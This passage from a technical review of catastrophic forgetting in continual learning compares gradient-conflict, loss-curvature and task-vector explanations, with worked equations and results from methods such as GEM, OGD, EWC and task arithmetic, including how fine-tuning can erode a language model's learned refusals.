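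*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses neural networks in a simulated parking task. The agents trained on perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps, then switched to diagonal parking at 25°. Two learning algorithms, PPO and Drama, lost much of their ability at perpendicular parking. A third, SAC, kept it as long as enough old experience remained in its replay buffer, a store of past examples that it continues to train on. The two parking tasks were equally similar for all three algorithms, so the difference must come from how each one learns and what data it still trains on.

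## The view that opposing gradients cause interference

The overlap between two tasks' representations cannot predict interference unless one also knows whether the tasks require compatible outputs. Gradients combine both pieces of information. In the linear model $f(x)=\theta\cdot g(x)$ from the previous section, the gradient of the loss on an example is its feature vector times the slope of the loss at the output. For an old example $x$ and a new example $x'$, the dot product of the two gradients is therefore

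$$\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(x')=\big(g(x)\cdot g(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

The first factor is the overlap. The two slopes have the same sign if both examples push the output in the same direction, and opposite signs if they push it in opposite directions. On this view, the angle between two tasks' gradients directly shows whether a training step on one will harm the other.

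### One step in two dimensions

Suppose the old task's gradient is (1, 0), the new task's gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) and the step size is 0.1. Both gradients have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6. A step on the new task moves the weights by −0.1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.06, −0.08). To first order, the new loss falls by 0.1 and the old loss rises by 0.06.

Projection prevents this rise by subtracting the part of the new gradient that lies along the old one:

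$$\tilde g=g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{old}}=(0,\,0.8)$$

The projected step is (0, −0.08), which leaves the old loss unchanged to first order. The new loss falls by only 0.064, which is 36% less than without projection. Projection also doesn't account for curvature. If the old loss had a curvature of 100 along the second axis, the projected step would raise the old loss by ½ × 100 × 0.08² = 0.32, more than five times the rise that projection removed.

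### Methods that remove the conflict

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, turned the angle test into a training method. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores some examples from each earlier task and recomputes their gradients at every step. If the new gradient has a negative dot product with any of these gradients, GEM replaces it with the closest gradient that has no negative dot product with them. It allows positive dot products, so training on later tasks can improve performance on earlier ones. On a sequence of 20 tasks with rotated images of digits, after one pass through the data, accuracy on the earlier tasks was on average 5 percentage points higher than when the network had just learned them.

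*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), that doesn't store old data. After each task, OGD stores gradients of the network's outputs (200 in the paper's experiments). It then removes any component along those directions from each new gradient. An output gradient shows how to change an answer but not whether the change would improve it, so OGD blocks helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

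The table compares both methods with plain sequential training, training on all tasks together, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers at the end of training.

| Test | Plain | EWC | Projection | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM: rotated digits, average of 20 tasks | 53 | 55 | 86 | 83 |
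| OGD: shuffled pixels, first of 5 tasks | 60.6 | 64.5 | 79.5 | 93.2 |
| OGD: rotated digits, first of 5 tasks | 62.9 | 61.9 | 75.6 | 92.1 |
| OGD: two digits per task, first of 5 tasks | 88.2 | 90.2 | 98.6 | 99.6 |

A-GEM, a version of GEM that saves computation by checking only the average old gradient, did better than OGD on the shuffled-pixel test (85.5%) and worse on the other two tests.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, applied the idea to joint training, where a network learns several tasks at once. Their method stores nothing, since every task's gradient is available at each step. When two gradients conflict, it projects each onto the plane perpendicular to the other; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. With this method, one network learned all 10 robot-manipulation tasks in one benchmark and about 70% of the 50 in a larger one, while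 ordinary joint training failed to learn half the tasks in either. On 20 image-classification tasks, the method reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks.

Yu and colleagues say that conflicting gradients do no harm on their own, because a step along the average gradient still lowers the total loss. They say conflict becomes harmful when it coincides with high curvature and a large difference in gradient size. This argument doesn't apply to sequential training, where the update doesn't include the old task's gradient, so nothing offsets even a mild conflict.

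The results for GEM and OGD are good evidence that the conflicting part of an update causes some of the forgetting. They don't show that the angle between gradients, measured before training, predicts how much a network will forget. GEM doesn't need that prediction because it checks the angle again at every step.

### Evidence from language models

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the link between gradients and forgetting question by question. They gave exam questions to five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then trained each model on the questions it had answered wrongly. For each question the model had answered correctly, they computed the dot product between that question's gradient and the gradient of the new training set. They ranked the questions with negative products by magnitude. On MMLU, the smallest Qwen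 model forgot 48.9% of the third with the most negative products and 1.4% of the third closest to zero. Every model forgot more of the most negative third on all four datasets, although the difference was small for the larger Llama model on medical questions (12.6% against 11.1%).

This is the most direct evidence from language models for the view, and a developer could compute the same ranking on the starting model. However, a dot product depends on the size of the gradients as well as the angle between them. Questions that a model only just answers correctly tend to have large gradients, and almost any further training could make the model answer them wrongly. Part of the result may therefore reflect how easily these answers are lost under any training. Comparing the ranking with one based on gradient size alone would show how much the angle adds.

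Yang and colleagues also compared ways to prevent forgetting. After plain fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen model forgot 21.4% of the MMLU questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 20.3% with EWC, 0.7% with OGD and 0.5% with A-GEM. With the two projection methods, OGD and A-GEM, the model also learned only about 19% of the new questions, compared with 24.8% with plain fine-tuning. The paper's own method freezes each weight on which the old and new gradients have opposite signs. With this method, the model forgot nothing and learned as much as with plain fine-tuning, but the method had access to every old question later used to measure forgetting. With only some of the old questions available, it reduced forgetting by 59% to 82% relative to plain fine-tuning. This result is a better guide to how well the method would protect abilities that the available questions don't cover.

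In reinforcement learning, two parts of the same loss can conflict. Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, studied GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and rewards the better ones. GRPO's loss also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They call the gradient of the reward part the plasticity gradient and that of the penalty the stability gradient. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and measured the cosine between the two gradients in each layer. The cosine stayed negative throughout training in the middle-to-deep MLP layers, which process each word position separately.

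The stability gradient, though, pulls the model's answers to the *new* problems back towards those of the reference model, so it is not the gradient of an old task. If training starts from the reference model, this gradient is zero at first. Once the rewards have moved the model away, the two gradients would tend to oppose each other even if the model had forgotten nothing. The persistent negative cosines are therefore weak evidence about interference.

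The paper's criticism of projection applies more widely. Gradients estimated from a few samples are noisy, and a full projection against a noisy gradient can remove useful learning. Qiang and colleagues instead subtract only a fraction $\alpha$ of the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{final}}=g_{\text{pla}}-\alpha\,\frac{g_{\text{pla}}\cdot g_{\text{sta}}}{\lVert g_{\text{sta}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{sta}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1/\sigma_{\text{sta}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{pla}}^2+1/\sigma_{\text{sta}}^2}$$

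where each $\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of that gradient. If the stability gradient is much the more precise of the two, $\alpha$ is near 1 and the formula becomes ordinary projection. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.6% with this method and 65.1% with standard GRPO, up from 64.1% before training. These scores mostly measure new learning, but the paper also reports that accuracy on competition problems rose without the usual loss in predicting ordinary text.

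*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) combines replay of old data with updates that favour agreement between the gradients of different batches during continued pretraining. Gradient alignment consistently improved both retention and new learning, with negligible extra computation. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) measures changes in activations, attention and weights but not the angles between gradients, so its results are not evidence for or against this view.

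### When the old task is already well learned

A network that has learned a task well has almost no loss gradient on it, because the slope of the loss with respect to the output is close to zero. If the old gradient in the example above were (0.001, 0), the cosine would still be −0.6, but the step would raise the old loss by only 0.00006 to first order. Nearly all the forgetting would then come from curvature.

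The cosine between two gradients is also unstable when one of them is tiny. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trained simulated electrical networks on pairs of tasks that ranged from identical to directly opposed. Forgetting increased as the gradients went from aligned to opposed, but the cosines varied more for the pairs in between, partly because one of the gradients can be very small for those pairs. The paper calls gradient overlap "a local diagnostic of task conflict" and not a complete theory of forgetting.

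This is a particular problem for refusals. Suppose the developer with the medical notes measures the old gradient on the aligned model's own replies to harmful requests. For replies $y$ sampled from the model, the expected gradient is exactly zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

A cosine computed from a finite sample of such replies would be pure noise. Human-written refusals do give a nonzero gradient, but much of it may reflect differences in wording rather than the decision to refuse.

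Farajtabar and colleagues avoid the problem by using output gradients, which don't vanish when the loss does, but these gradients don't distinguish harm from help. Using margins, which Su and Zhang track for facts, might preserve that distinction. A margin is the right answer's lead over its closest rival. Its gradient generally doesn't vanish after good training, and a fall in the margin always means a move towards forgetting. For refusals, the developer could use the gap between a refusal and a compliant reply.

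GEM works with loss gradients because the gradient of the old loss, which is near zero at a minimum, becomes nonzero again as soon as the weights move. Near the minimum, it is approximately $H\Delta$ after a weight change of $\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the old loss. GEM can therefore correct forgetting soon after it begins, even though the angle between the old and new gradients at the start of training on the new task would not have predicted it.

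### Small cosines in large networks

In a large network, unrelated gradients are almost perpendicular, and noise also pushes the measured cosines of related gradients closer to zero. If only a tenth of each estimated gradient's squared length is signal and the rest is independent noise, a true cosine of −0.6 will be measured as about −0.06. A small cosine can therefore mean either that the tasks barely interact or that the batches were too small.

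A small cosine can still matter. Su and Zhang's local model predicted changes in margins very accurately when they moved the weights along directions taken from the facts' gradients. With random directions, the correlation between predicted and actual changes fell to 0.057, because the effects were smaller than the numerical noise in the network's calculations. Most directions hardly affect a given fact, so a small component along its gradient may cause most of the damage.

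Defenders of the view also point out that one cosine for the whole network averages out the conflict, so they measure it by layer, as Qiang and colleagues do, or by example, as Yang and colleagues do. Researchers also use per-example gradient scores to filter out training data that would weaken refusals. But finer measurements create more chances to find conflict by accident, and choosing the layer with the most negative cosine after looking at all of them creates the same selection problem as choosing the highest CKA score.

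Two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs on about half of the weights. Yang and colleagues found a similar share in the Qwen models, 47% to 58%, and a clearer excess in the Llama models, at 54% to 76%. The size of the weights' contributions to the gradients' dot product is more informative than the number of opposite signs. For the smallest Qwen model on MMLU, the conflicting weights contributed −1,851 and the others +692.

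### From one step to a whole run

Even a perfectly measured angle between gradients describes only one point in training. GEM assumes that the loss is locally linear, and OGD assumes that gradients stored at the end of the old task remain accurate afterwards. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that OGD is robust to forgetting in the limit where the network's output gradients stay fixed during training, but stressed that changes in these gradients matter in practice. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates weakened OGD, which is consistent with the weights leaving the region where the stored gradients apply. OGD and the methods they compared it with all failed considerably when the tasks were very different, such as digits rotated by more than 90°.

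Su and Zhang proved that this limit extends beyond angles. Two smooth systems can match exactly near the starting point, in their values, their noise and any chosen number of derivatives, and still differ by any amount in the probability of a later event such as forgetting. A better measurement at the starting point cannot remove this uncertainty without further assumptions about the rest of the run. In their experiments, on the facts for which the simplified version of their bound failed, the final margin varied between runs by a median of 14.6 times what the linear model predicted.

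Defenders of this view respond by measuring the angle repeatedly during training, so it gives an early sign of interference but no longer predicts it before training starts. This suits a developer who has already chosen a dataset and wants to limit the damage. It is less useful for comparing many datasets, because each one needs its own run and the measurements add computation. GEM took 135 seconds on the rotated digits, compared with 11 for plain training. Su and Zhang's probes, which track the effect of small nudges along a reference run, took as much computation as a median of 38 complete runs of 40 steps each.

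## The view that the curvature of the old task's loss decides what is lost

Once the old task is well learned and the gradient of its loss has vanished, only the curvature term of the expansion is left, so forgetting is approximately $\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $H$ is the Hessian of the old loss. On the curvature view, forgetting therefore depends on whether the new training moves the weights in directions along which the old loss rises steeply.

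Suppose that the old loss depends on two weights, with its minimum where both are zero and curvatures of 100 and 1:

$$L_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\left(100\,w_1^2+w_2^2\right)$$

Moving $w_1$ by 0.1 raises the old task's loss by 0.5, while moving $w_2$ by the same amount raises it by 0.005. Update size and gradient conflict are the same for both changes. A small part of an update can also cause most of the increase in loss. If a step of length 0.1 has only 10% of its squared length along $w_1$, the loss rises by 0.0545, and 92% of that comes from $w_1$.

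*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in practice, where weight changes of comparable length after fine-tuning on a narrow task can accompany very different effects on a model's broader abilities.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The first widely used method based on this idea was EWC, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC adds a penalty to the new task's loss for moving each weight away from its old value $\theta_i^*$:

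$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $F_i$ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Each term penalizes changes to one weight, more strongly if that weight matters more to the old task. The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. The posterior distribution over the weights contains all the information the old data provide about them, and it serves as the prior for the new training. This distribution is intractable, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it by a Gaussian centred on the old weights, which gives a quadratic penalty because the logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic.

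In the two-weight example, let the new task's loss be $\tfrac12[(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-1)^2]$, which starts at 1. With $\lambda=1$, EWC moves $w_1$ to about 0.01 and $w_2$ to 0.5. The new loss falls to 0.62 and the old loss rises to 0.13. A penalty that treated both weights alike would have to keep both weights near 0.05 to hold the old loss to 0.13, and the new loss would fall only to 0.90.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same contrast when a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks with differently shuffled pixels. Plain training forgot the earlier tasks, and a uniform penalty protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. EWC preserved the earlier tasks while still learning new ones. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, capping each game's score at 1. The combined score for the ten games stayed below 1 with plain training, whereas agents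 with EWC learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks. A replication with the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that EWC forgets significantly less than plain training and learns new tasks slightly less efficiently.

In one of the original experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher diagonal directly by training an agent on a single game and adding random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on the weights with low Fisher values did less harm than uniform noise, so the diagonal carries information about which weights matter. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect according to the Fisher estimate did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

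EWC's penalty uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it can also overestimate or underestimate the damage to the old task. If that task depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount is harmless, but EWC penalises it. Raising both by that amount does twice the damage that the penalty accounts for. This may be part of why EWC did little better than plain training in the comparisons with GEM and OGD, although the strength of the penalty matters too. Researchers have since applied the Fisher matrix to refusals.

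### Why new updates find the steep directions

In a trained network, the old task's loss rises steeply along only a tiny share of directions. An update in a random direction would mostly miss them, so the network would forget very little. Peng and colleagues found that at the first step of new training, nearly 10% of the real update's squared length lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions, about 167 times the share expected by chance.

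They observed this in three image-classifier designs that learned ten classes of CIFAR-100 photographs and then ten others. They also observed it when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was classifying sentences by sentiment. They call it adversarial alignment because the new training acts like an attack on the most vulnerable parts of the old knowledge.

In their split of forgetting into alignment, update size and average curvature, the alignment factor for $d$ weights is

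$$\alpha=\frac{d\;\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\operatorname{tr}(H)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures. The average curvature measures how robust the old task is to random weight changes, for which $\alpha$ is about 1. In the two-weight example, $\alpha$ is 1.98 for the step along $w_1$ and 0.02 for the step along $w_2$. It can't exceed the number of weights, which leaves room for far larger values in a real network. Peng and colleagues measured values of around 1,000 during the first 80 steps, so by the second-order estimate, random updates of the same size would have done about a thousandth of the damage.

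Similarity between the tasks' data cannot fully explain the alignment. It also appeared between tasks on photographs and tasks on sentences, and when the new task used a random rotation of the old inputs, after preprocessing had removed the correlations between pixels. Peng and colleagues concluded that the trained weights must contain the information about which directions are steep.

Their explanation uses a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear in between. For layer $i$, write $A_i$ for the product of the matrices above it and $B_i$ for the product of those below. The new task's gradient for this layer, and the change in the old outputs when the layer changes by $\Delta W_i$, are

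$$G_i=A_i^\top E\,X_{\text{new}}^\top B_i^\top,\qquad \text{change in old outputs}=A_i\,\Delta W_i\,B_i\,X_{\text{old}}$$

where $E$ holds the errors on the new task and the columns of each $X$ are inputs. The same $A_i$ and $B_i$ appear in both expressions. Training on the old task with standard weight regularisation leaves these products nearly low-rank, meaning that they pass on signals strongly in a few directions and almost block the rest. The new gradient has to pass through them, so it ends up mostly in those few directions, and the old outputs are sensitive to exactly the same ones. The two datasets need not resemble each other.

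A network with a single layer has no other layers to filter the gradient, so this mechanism is absent. For $L$ layers and inputs of dimension $n$, Peng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound at the first step of new training:

$$\alpha\;\gtrsim\;\frac{L\,n}{2\,\operatorname{erank}\!\big(\Sigma^{2(1-1/L)}\big)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ contains the singular values of the old task's input–output correlation, and erank is a soft count of how many of them are large. If the inputs have 784 pixels and the task has ten equal nonzero singular values, the bound is ½ for one layer, about 78 for two and 392 for ten. Depth also raises the exponent, so if the singular values are unequal, the largest dominate more. In experiments with linear networks on handwritten digits, alignment did not depend on the task's rank in one-layer networks, but it fell as rank increased in networks with two or more layers.

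This challenges the theorems behind the overlap view, most of which concern models with a single trained layer, where the data largely determine forgetting. In a deep network, the structure left by the old training can cause heavy forgetting even when the tasks have little in common.

The proof covers only deep linear networks, only the first step, and only new tasks made by randomly rotating the old one. It also assumes the network has learned the old task almost perfectly. In nonlinear networks the alignment is an empirical observation, and Peng and colleagues leave open how it arises. They conjecture that further training first strengthens the alignment and later weakens it, as new features raise the rank of the weights. None of these networks was pretrained, which is another reason for caution in applying the results to language models.

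If updates from almost any new task move along the steep directions, curvature may explain why forgetting is severe without predicting which dataset will cause the most. Ranking datasets would require $\alpha$ to differ reliably between them, and these experiments do not test whether it does.

### Projecting on both sides of a layer

Many gradient projection methods multiply each layer's gradient by a matrix that removes the directions occupied by the old task's inputs to that layer. Peng and colleagues argue that these methods work mainly by avoiding steep directions rather than by removing gradient conflict, because the gradient term accounted for little of the forgetting in their experiments. The methods reduced $\alpha$ from about 1,000 to about 100.

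The remaining alignment comes from the other side of the layer. The first layer has no layers below it, so its inputs are not confined to a few directions, but the error signal that reaches it has passed back through all the layers above. Their method, backGP, adds a second projection:

$$G_i'=P_{\text{out}}\,G_i\,P_{\text{in}}$$

$P_{\text{in}}$ is the usual projection. $P_{\text{out}}$ removes the main directions of the old loss's gradients with respect to the layer's outputs.

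The table shows the effect on AdamNSCL, one of the three projection methods tested. The regularisation keeps the weight matrices from becoming low-rank, which also makes new tasks easier to learn. Each entry gives the final accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the average drop, in percentage points, on each earlier task since the model learned it.

| Test | AdamNSCL | With regularisation | With regularisation and backGP |
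|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 in 10 tasks | 78.0 (9.2) | 82.0 (8.4) | 86.6 (1.4) |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks | 76.0 (14.0) | 82.9 (10.7) | 90.3 (0.9) |
| TinyImageNet in 25 tasks | 52.7 (16.7) | 68.8 (9.1) | 73.2 (0.9) |

Across all three methods and benchmarks, backGP reduced forgetting by an average of 8.1 percentage points and raised final accuracy by 5.9. Adding the regularisation brought these gains over the original projection methods to 10.8 and 12.7 points. However, the networks learned each new task slightly less well. With AdamNSCL, accuracy on each task immediately after training on it fell by about 2 to 3 points.

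backGP reduced alignment further, while the size of the updates and the total curvature stayed the same or increased. This makes it good evidence that the direction of the updates matters. It is weaker evidence for the low-rank explanation, because blocking changes to the old outputs should reduce forgetting whatever caused the alignment.

### An exact formula when features are frozen

The curvature and overlap views coincide when training changes only the final linear layer of a network. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, shows that under squared loss, if the old task starts with no avoidable error, forgetting is then exactly

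$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\Sigma_{\text{old}}\,\Delta,\qquad \Sigma_{\text{old}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)\,\phi(x)^\top\big]$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of frozen features for an old input $x$. Störk calls this quantity interference energy. The matrix $\Sigma_{\text{old}}$ describes the old task's representations and is also the Hessian of its loss. An update harms the old task only through its component in the directions that old inputs activate. The formula matched measured forgetting to machine precision on 160 random pairs of tasks, as it should, since it is an algebraic identity. On pairs of tasks built from images of digits, the correlation was 0.999.

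If two tasks require different answers along a shared direction, no update can satisfy both. In one of Störk's examples, plain training raised the old task's loss by 13.94. Projecting the update away from the old task's directions kept that loss at zero but moved the full loss of 13.94 to the new task.

Projection can block useful learning when the tasks are compatible. On a sequence of rotated digits, it eliminated forgetting but reached a final accuracy of 68.4%, below the 71.4% of plain training. EWC reached 72.7%, and Störk's own method, which projects only when the tasks' feature directions overlap too little, reached 77.1%.

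When all the layers train, the features change and the formula becomes approximate. In shallow networks, its predictions correlated with actual forgetting at about 0.93 to 0.95, except at large step sizes. In deeper ones, the correlation fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Störk restores it to 1.00 by replacing the starting curvature with a weighted average along the straight line from the old weights to the new:

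$$\bar H=2\int_0^1(1-t)\,H(\theta+t\Delta)\,dt$$

The perfect correlation is unsurprising, because with this average the expansion of the old loss is exact for any smooth loss. Computing the average also requires the final weights, and anyone who has those can measure the old loss directly. For forecasting, the correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 is the relevant one.

Störk also estimated how much forgetting is unavoidable when a language model continues pretraining on four kinds of text, one after another. Conflicts between the texts could account for at most 0.005 nats per token (a unit of prediction loss), while the observed forgetting was 0.16 to 0.40. At least 97% of the forgetting was therefore avoidable in principle.

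### Curvature in language models

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) studies a reversed case, in which the old task is what a model learned in fine-tuning and the new training returns to pretraining data. It uses Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. At each step, the study splits the change in the fine-tuning loss into a gradient term and a curvature term. It also varies the "concentration", the share of fine-tuning data in the original fine-tuning mix.

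The more concentrated the fine-tuning data, the more the curvature term mattered. The fine-tuning loss became steeper specifically along the direction that later training moved the weights, so curvature could erase the fine-tuned behaviour even when the two gradients did not conflict. If this holds in larger models, later training could easily erase refusals learned from highly concentrated safety data, even if it doesn't oppose them. It would also help explain why mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning makes the learned behaviour last longer.

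Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the curvature before fine-tuning by pretraining models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks weights whose loss stays low under small changes. When models with 60 million parameters were fine-tuned on computer code to the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 after SAM pretraining and 0.5 after ordinary pretraining. The SAM model also had lower curvature along the fine-tuning update.

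They then applied SAM only in the last phase of training OLMo-2-1B. Before fine-tuning, the resulting model had a slightly lower average benchmark score (42.9 against 43.2). Its scores then dropped 31% less after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instructions, but SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music data. General flatness evidently protects against many updates but not all, and Watts and colleagues do not establish which properties of the new data determine whether it helps.

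### Approximation error and cost

Watts and colleagues also checked how well $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ predicts forgetting in the 60-million-parameter models, using the actual update from each run. The formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning. It was fairly accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and after short pretraining, but became less accurate as the learning rate or the length of pretraining increased. A developer who used it to compare fine-tuning datasets could therefore misjudge which causes more forgetting if the learning rates differed, even with the exact Hessian and the final weights.

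Curvature is also difficult to compute for large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs* that multiplying the Hessian by a vector requires second derivatives, which fast attention code such as Flash Attention typically doesn't support. Finding the largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of these products and may still fail to converge. Most studies have therefore been limited to models with around 10 million parameters.

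Their cheaper alternative takes the update direction $u$ from the new data and finds the smallest step along it that raises the old loss:

$$\eta_c=\inf\{\eta>0:\;L_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta u)>L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\}$$

The quantity $2/\eta_c$ is called the relative critical sharpness. Finding it typically takes five or six evaluations of the loss, needs no second derivatives and leaves the model unchanged, so it counts as a forecast.

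Kalra and colleagues used this measure on OLMo-2 7B to decide how much pretraining data to mix into further training on mathematics. By this measure, a mix with about 70% pretraining data allowed the largest step without harming any of the tasks they checked. When they trained the model on a range of mixes, about 60% gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge. The result is encouraging at a realistic scale, but choosing the proportions of two known sources is easier than ranking unrelated datasets.

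The measure would also have to change before the developer with the medical notes could use it for refusals. If the old loss is exactly at a minimum with positive curvature along $u$, any step raises it, so $\eta_c$ is zero for every new dataset. The developer could instead find the step that raises the loss on refusals by a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$. Near a minimum, this step is about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/(u^\top Hu)}$, so the revised measure would rank datasets by the curvature along their first update. It would still not account for later changes in direction or curvature, and in Störk's deeper networks the starting curvature was a poor predictor even with the complete weight change.

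## The view that interference shows in the weight changes themselves

Gradient and curvature measures both need examples of the old task, but another group of measures needs only weights. Researchers fine-tune a model separately on two tasks and compare the resulting weight changes, called task vectors. If the tasks change separate parts of the network, learning one should not affect performance on the other. The idea comes from model merging, in which developers combine separately trained models by adding their weight changes. Researchers have since applied it to sequential training.

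### Adding and subtracting abilities

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced task vectors. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, separately on eight image-classification tasks. Adding two of the resulting task vectors to the pretrained weights gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two fine-tuned models. The best model made with all eight vectors kept 91.2%.

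In the largest CLIP model, subtracting task vectors cut average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random weight change of the same size in each layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but lowered target-task accuracy only to 60.9%, so the loss on the target tasks depended far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

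Subtracting a task vector also worked on a language model. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised the share of toxic text it produced from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting that task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8% and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Ilharco and colleagues found that most pairs of task vectors were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were pairs from related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. They speculated that near-orthogonality allows task vectors to be added with so little interference. On this view, each skill has its own direction in weight space, and a cosine near zero between two task vectors would mean that the skills are independent.

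### Why orthogonal updates can still interfere

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what task arithmetic requires. Let $D_i$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $i$, and let $\alpha_t$ be the scale at which each task vector $\tau_t$ enters the sum. A model is weight-disentangled if

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases}f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i) & \text{if } x\in D_i\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task}\end{cases}$$

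Orthogonal weight changes don't guarantee that each task vector affects the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs.

A linear model with three weights is enough to show this. Let $f(x)=w\cdot x$, starting from $w=0$. Task A has the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with label 1. Task B has the single input (1, −1, 1), with label 3. Separate training by gradient descent gives

$$\tau_A=(1,1,0),\qquad \tau_B=(1,-1,1),\qquad \tau_A\cdot\tau_B=0$$

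The task vectors are exactly orthogonal. Their sum is (2, 0, 1), which still solves task B but gives outputs of 2 and 0 on task A, where both should be 1. Training on A and then on B ends at the same weights, so this is also an example of forgetting. The tasks are compatible, since the weights (1, 1, 3) would solve both.

To avoid interfering with task A, $\tau_B$ would have to be perpendicular to *each* of task A's inputs. Being perpendicular to $\tau_A$, which is a combination of those inputs, is a much weaker condition. The curvature view leads to the same conclusion, because adding $\tau_B$ at a minimum of task A's loss raises that loss by about $\tfrac12\tau_B^\top H_A\tau_B$, which does not contain $\tau_A$.

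Two orthogonal weight changes that are harmless alone can also interfere when combined, if the network's output is nonlinear in its weights. For example, let $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, with both weights at zero. Raising either weight alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both changes it to $x$.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured disentanglement directly, by counting how often a model's predicted class changes when another task's vector is added to its own. In CLIP, these changes were rare close to the pretrained weights and became more common when the vectors were scaled beyond their trained length. They also fine-tuned a linearised version of the smallest model, in which the outputs are a linear function of the weights. This raised average accuracy after adding eight task vectors from 71.4% to 76.5%.

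Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights, the smallest model averaged 48.5% accuracy after training on each task separately. Adding the eight task vectors together gave 5.5%, about what the untrained network scored. This fits the finding from the 1990s that pretraining can prevent catastrophic interference.

### Small cosines in low-rank updates

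A small cosine is even less informative with LoRA, because each run starts from its own random $A$ in the update $BA$. Early in training, $A$ has hardly moved, so the update is roughly the gradient restricted to $r$ random input directions. Two runs that receive identical gradients therefore produce updates whose cosine is only about $r/d$, where $d$ is the width of the layer's input. For rank 8 and width 4,096, the cosine is about 0.002.

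*Mostly Reading* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.0066 over 11,175 pairs of adapters (sets of LoRA weights) trained on different documents. Identical gradients would have given about 0.0018. The distances between updates still reflected their content. On average, 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbours came from the same subject area, compared with 16% by chance. Updates can therefore be very similar even when their cosine is close to zero.

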